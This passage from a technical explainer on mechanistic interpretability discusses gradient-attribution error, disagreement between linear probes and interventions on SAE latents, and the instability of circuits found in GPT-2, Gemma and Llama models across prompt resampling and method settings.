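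The errors come from extrapolating a small change to a large one. Suppose a probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and one latent contributes all of x = 6. The probability is 0.998, and the curve is so flat there that the gradient predicts a fall of 0.015 from ablating the latent. The actual fall is 0.498. The gradient can also predict a large change where full ablation produces none, if the output rises and then falls as a latent grows. Redundancy causes errors too, since the derivative is close to zero for a latent if another would compensate for its removal.

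Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate how deleting each token of a prompt in turn would change the output, correcting the gradient with higher-order terms. Their method computes the first-order effects exactly, estimates the higher-order terms from random combinations of tokens, and directly measures the few deletions whose estimates are least certain. For a given accuracy, the number of model evaluations does not grow with prompt length.

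Liaw and colleagues assume *stability* instead of sparsity, which requires the combined size of the higher-order terms to shrink quickly. Stability limits the sum of the squared first-order effects but not their number, so the signal can be dense. Measurements on Llama 3.2 1B were consistent with the assumption, though the experiment used only a small retrieval task.

### Comparing probes with interventions

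In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured how much probes and interventions disagree about the same SAE latents. They studied GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capitals, completing patterns and doing simple arithmetic.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method that ranks latents by their statistical importance across prompts put one latent first, but ablating it barely changed the probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. The gradient predicted both results closely. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how common the problem is.

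Their main theoretical result splits the disagreement into three parts. Let ρ be the change that a linear probe predicts, which is the slope of the output on a latent's score multiplied by the average size of the edit. Let α be the first-order effect of the edit, which is the gradient multiplied by the edit and averaged over prompts. Then

ρ − α = s + c − e

- The term s, which they call the Stein residual, is the error from using a slope fitted across prompts in place of the model's average local sensitivity. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations.
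- The omitted-variable term, c, arises because other activations tend to change along with the latent's score across prompts, while the edit changes only some of them.
- The term e is the covariance between the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it. It is zero for steering, which makes the same edit on every prompt, but can be large for ablating a latent that is rarely active.

Their simplest case resembles the earlier example of latents x and z side by side, but with a correlation of 1 instead of 0.8. The probe's slope is 1 and the edit has no effect, so the omitted-variable term accounts for the whole gap between them.

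For latents that passed the importance tests, the first-order effect of steering was typically only 3% to 5% as large as the probe's coefficient, compared with 41% to 59% for the omitted-variable term and 58% to 92% for the Stein residual. Adjusting for other latents could therefore close only part of the gap between the coefficient and the steering effect.

Guo and colleagues then ablated single latents and checked which method had predicted the direction of the change:

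| Model | Gradient has the right sign | Probe has the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probes do worse than coin flips partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. A probe that reads only the last token of a prompt predicts no change for a latent that is active only on earlier tokens, even if ablating it has a large effect. Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average over all positions, which avoided most of these failures but still overestimated the effects.

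Each probe also used only one latent, with no controls, and the main estimates used groups of at most eleven prompts. Guo and colleagues report that their checks for sampling noise support the same conclusions. The results show how badly an unadjusted probe can predict an intervention, but they don't measure how often a lasso-based test rejects a true null.

The gradients predicted the effects of small steering steps almost perfectly, and usually had the right sign when the step equalled the latent's highest observed activation. But at five times that size, the error was more than half the predicted effect for most latents. In 28 comparisons using steps equal to the highest observed activation, the gradient identified the latent with the largest steering effect 16 times, compared with three times for the importance statistic and once for the probe coefficient.

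### How much attributions vary between samples

An attribution on one prompt describes only that prompt. Researchers average the scores over many prompts to make a claim about a behaviour, and the average has sampling error.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effects of connections between components in GPT-2 small vary across prompts. When they intervened on each connection directly, the standard deviation of its effect was typically about half the mean. Gradient estimates varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

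A test can still detect an average effect despite variation of this size. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts is ten standard errors from zero. A t-test of this average needs no sparsity assumption, because the researcher has measured each connection separately.

Ranking the connections is much harder. Suppose two connections have average effects of 1.0 and 1.1, with standard deviations equal to their means and independent errors. With 100 prompts, the weaker one will have the higher estimated effect about 25% of the time. If a behaviour depends on hundreds of connections of similar strength, many will lie close to any cut-off, and a new sample of prompts will lead to a different selection even though all of them matter.

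Méloux and colleagues found circuits that changed in this way. They resampled their prompts with replacement 100 times and repeated the search each time. They then measured the overlap between each pair of circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one of the two. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. Newly generated or paraphrased prompts gave overlaps of 0.79 and 0.80, so the resampling may overstate how much a fresh dataset would change the result. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report this stability, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable.

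The choice of method can matter more than the choice of prompts. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit searches on GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, all for a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. About half of the combinations produced a usable circuit, and the median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%. The overlap was low partly because the circuits ranged from ten connections to thousands, and a small circuit can overlap only slightly with a large one even if the large one contains all of it.

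Mahale also converted each circuit into a short statement about how the model works, and the statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common attributed it mainly to late layers. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, 27% of pairs still differed on which layers mattered most. The choice of prompts sampled in the search made almost no difference. The study covers one model and one task.

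Not all of these disagreements are false positives. Some settings change what replaces an ablated activation, such as zero, an average or the value from another prompt, and the intervention null changes with the replacement. A connection can therefore matter under one replacement and have no effect under another.
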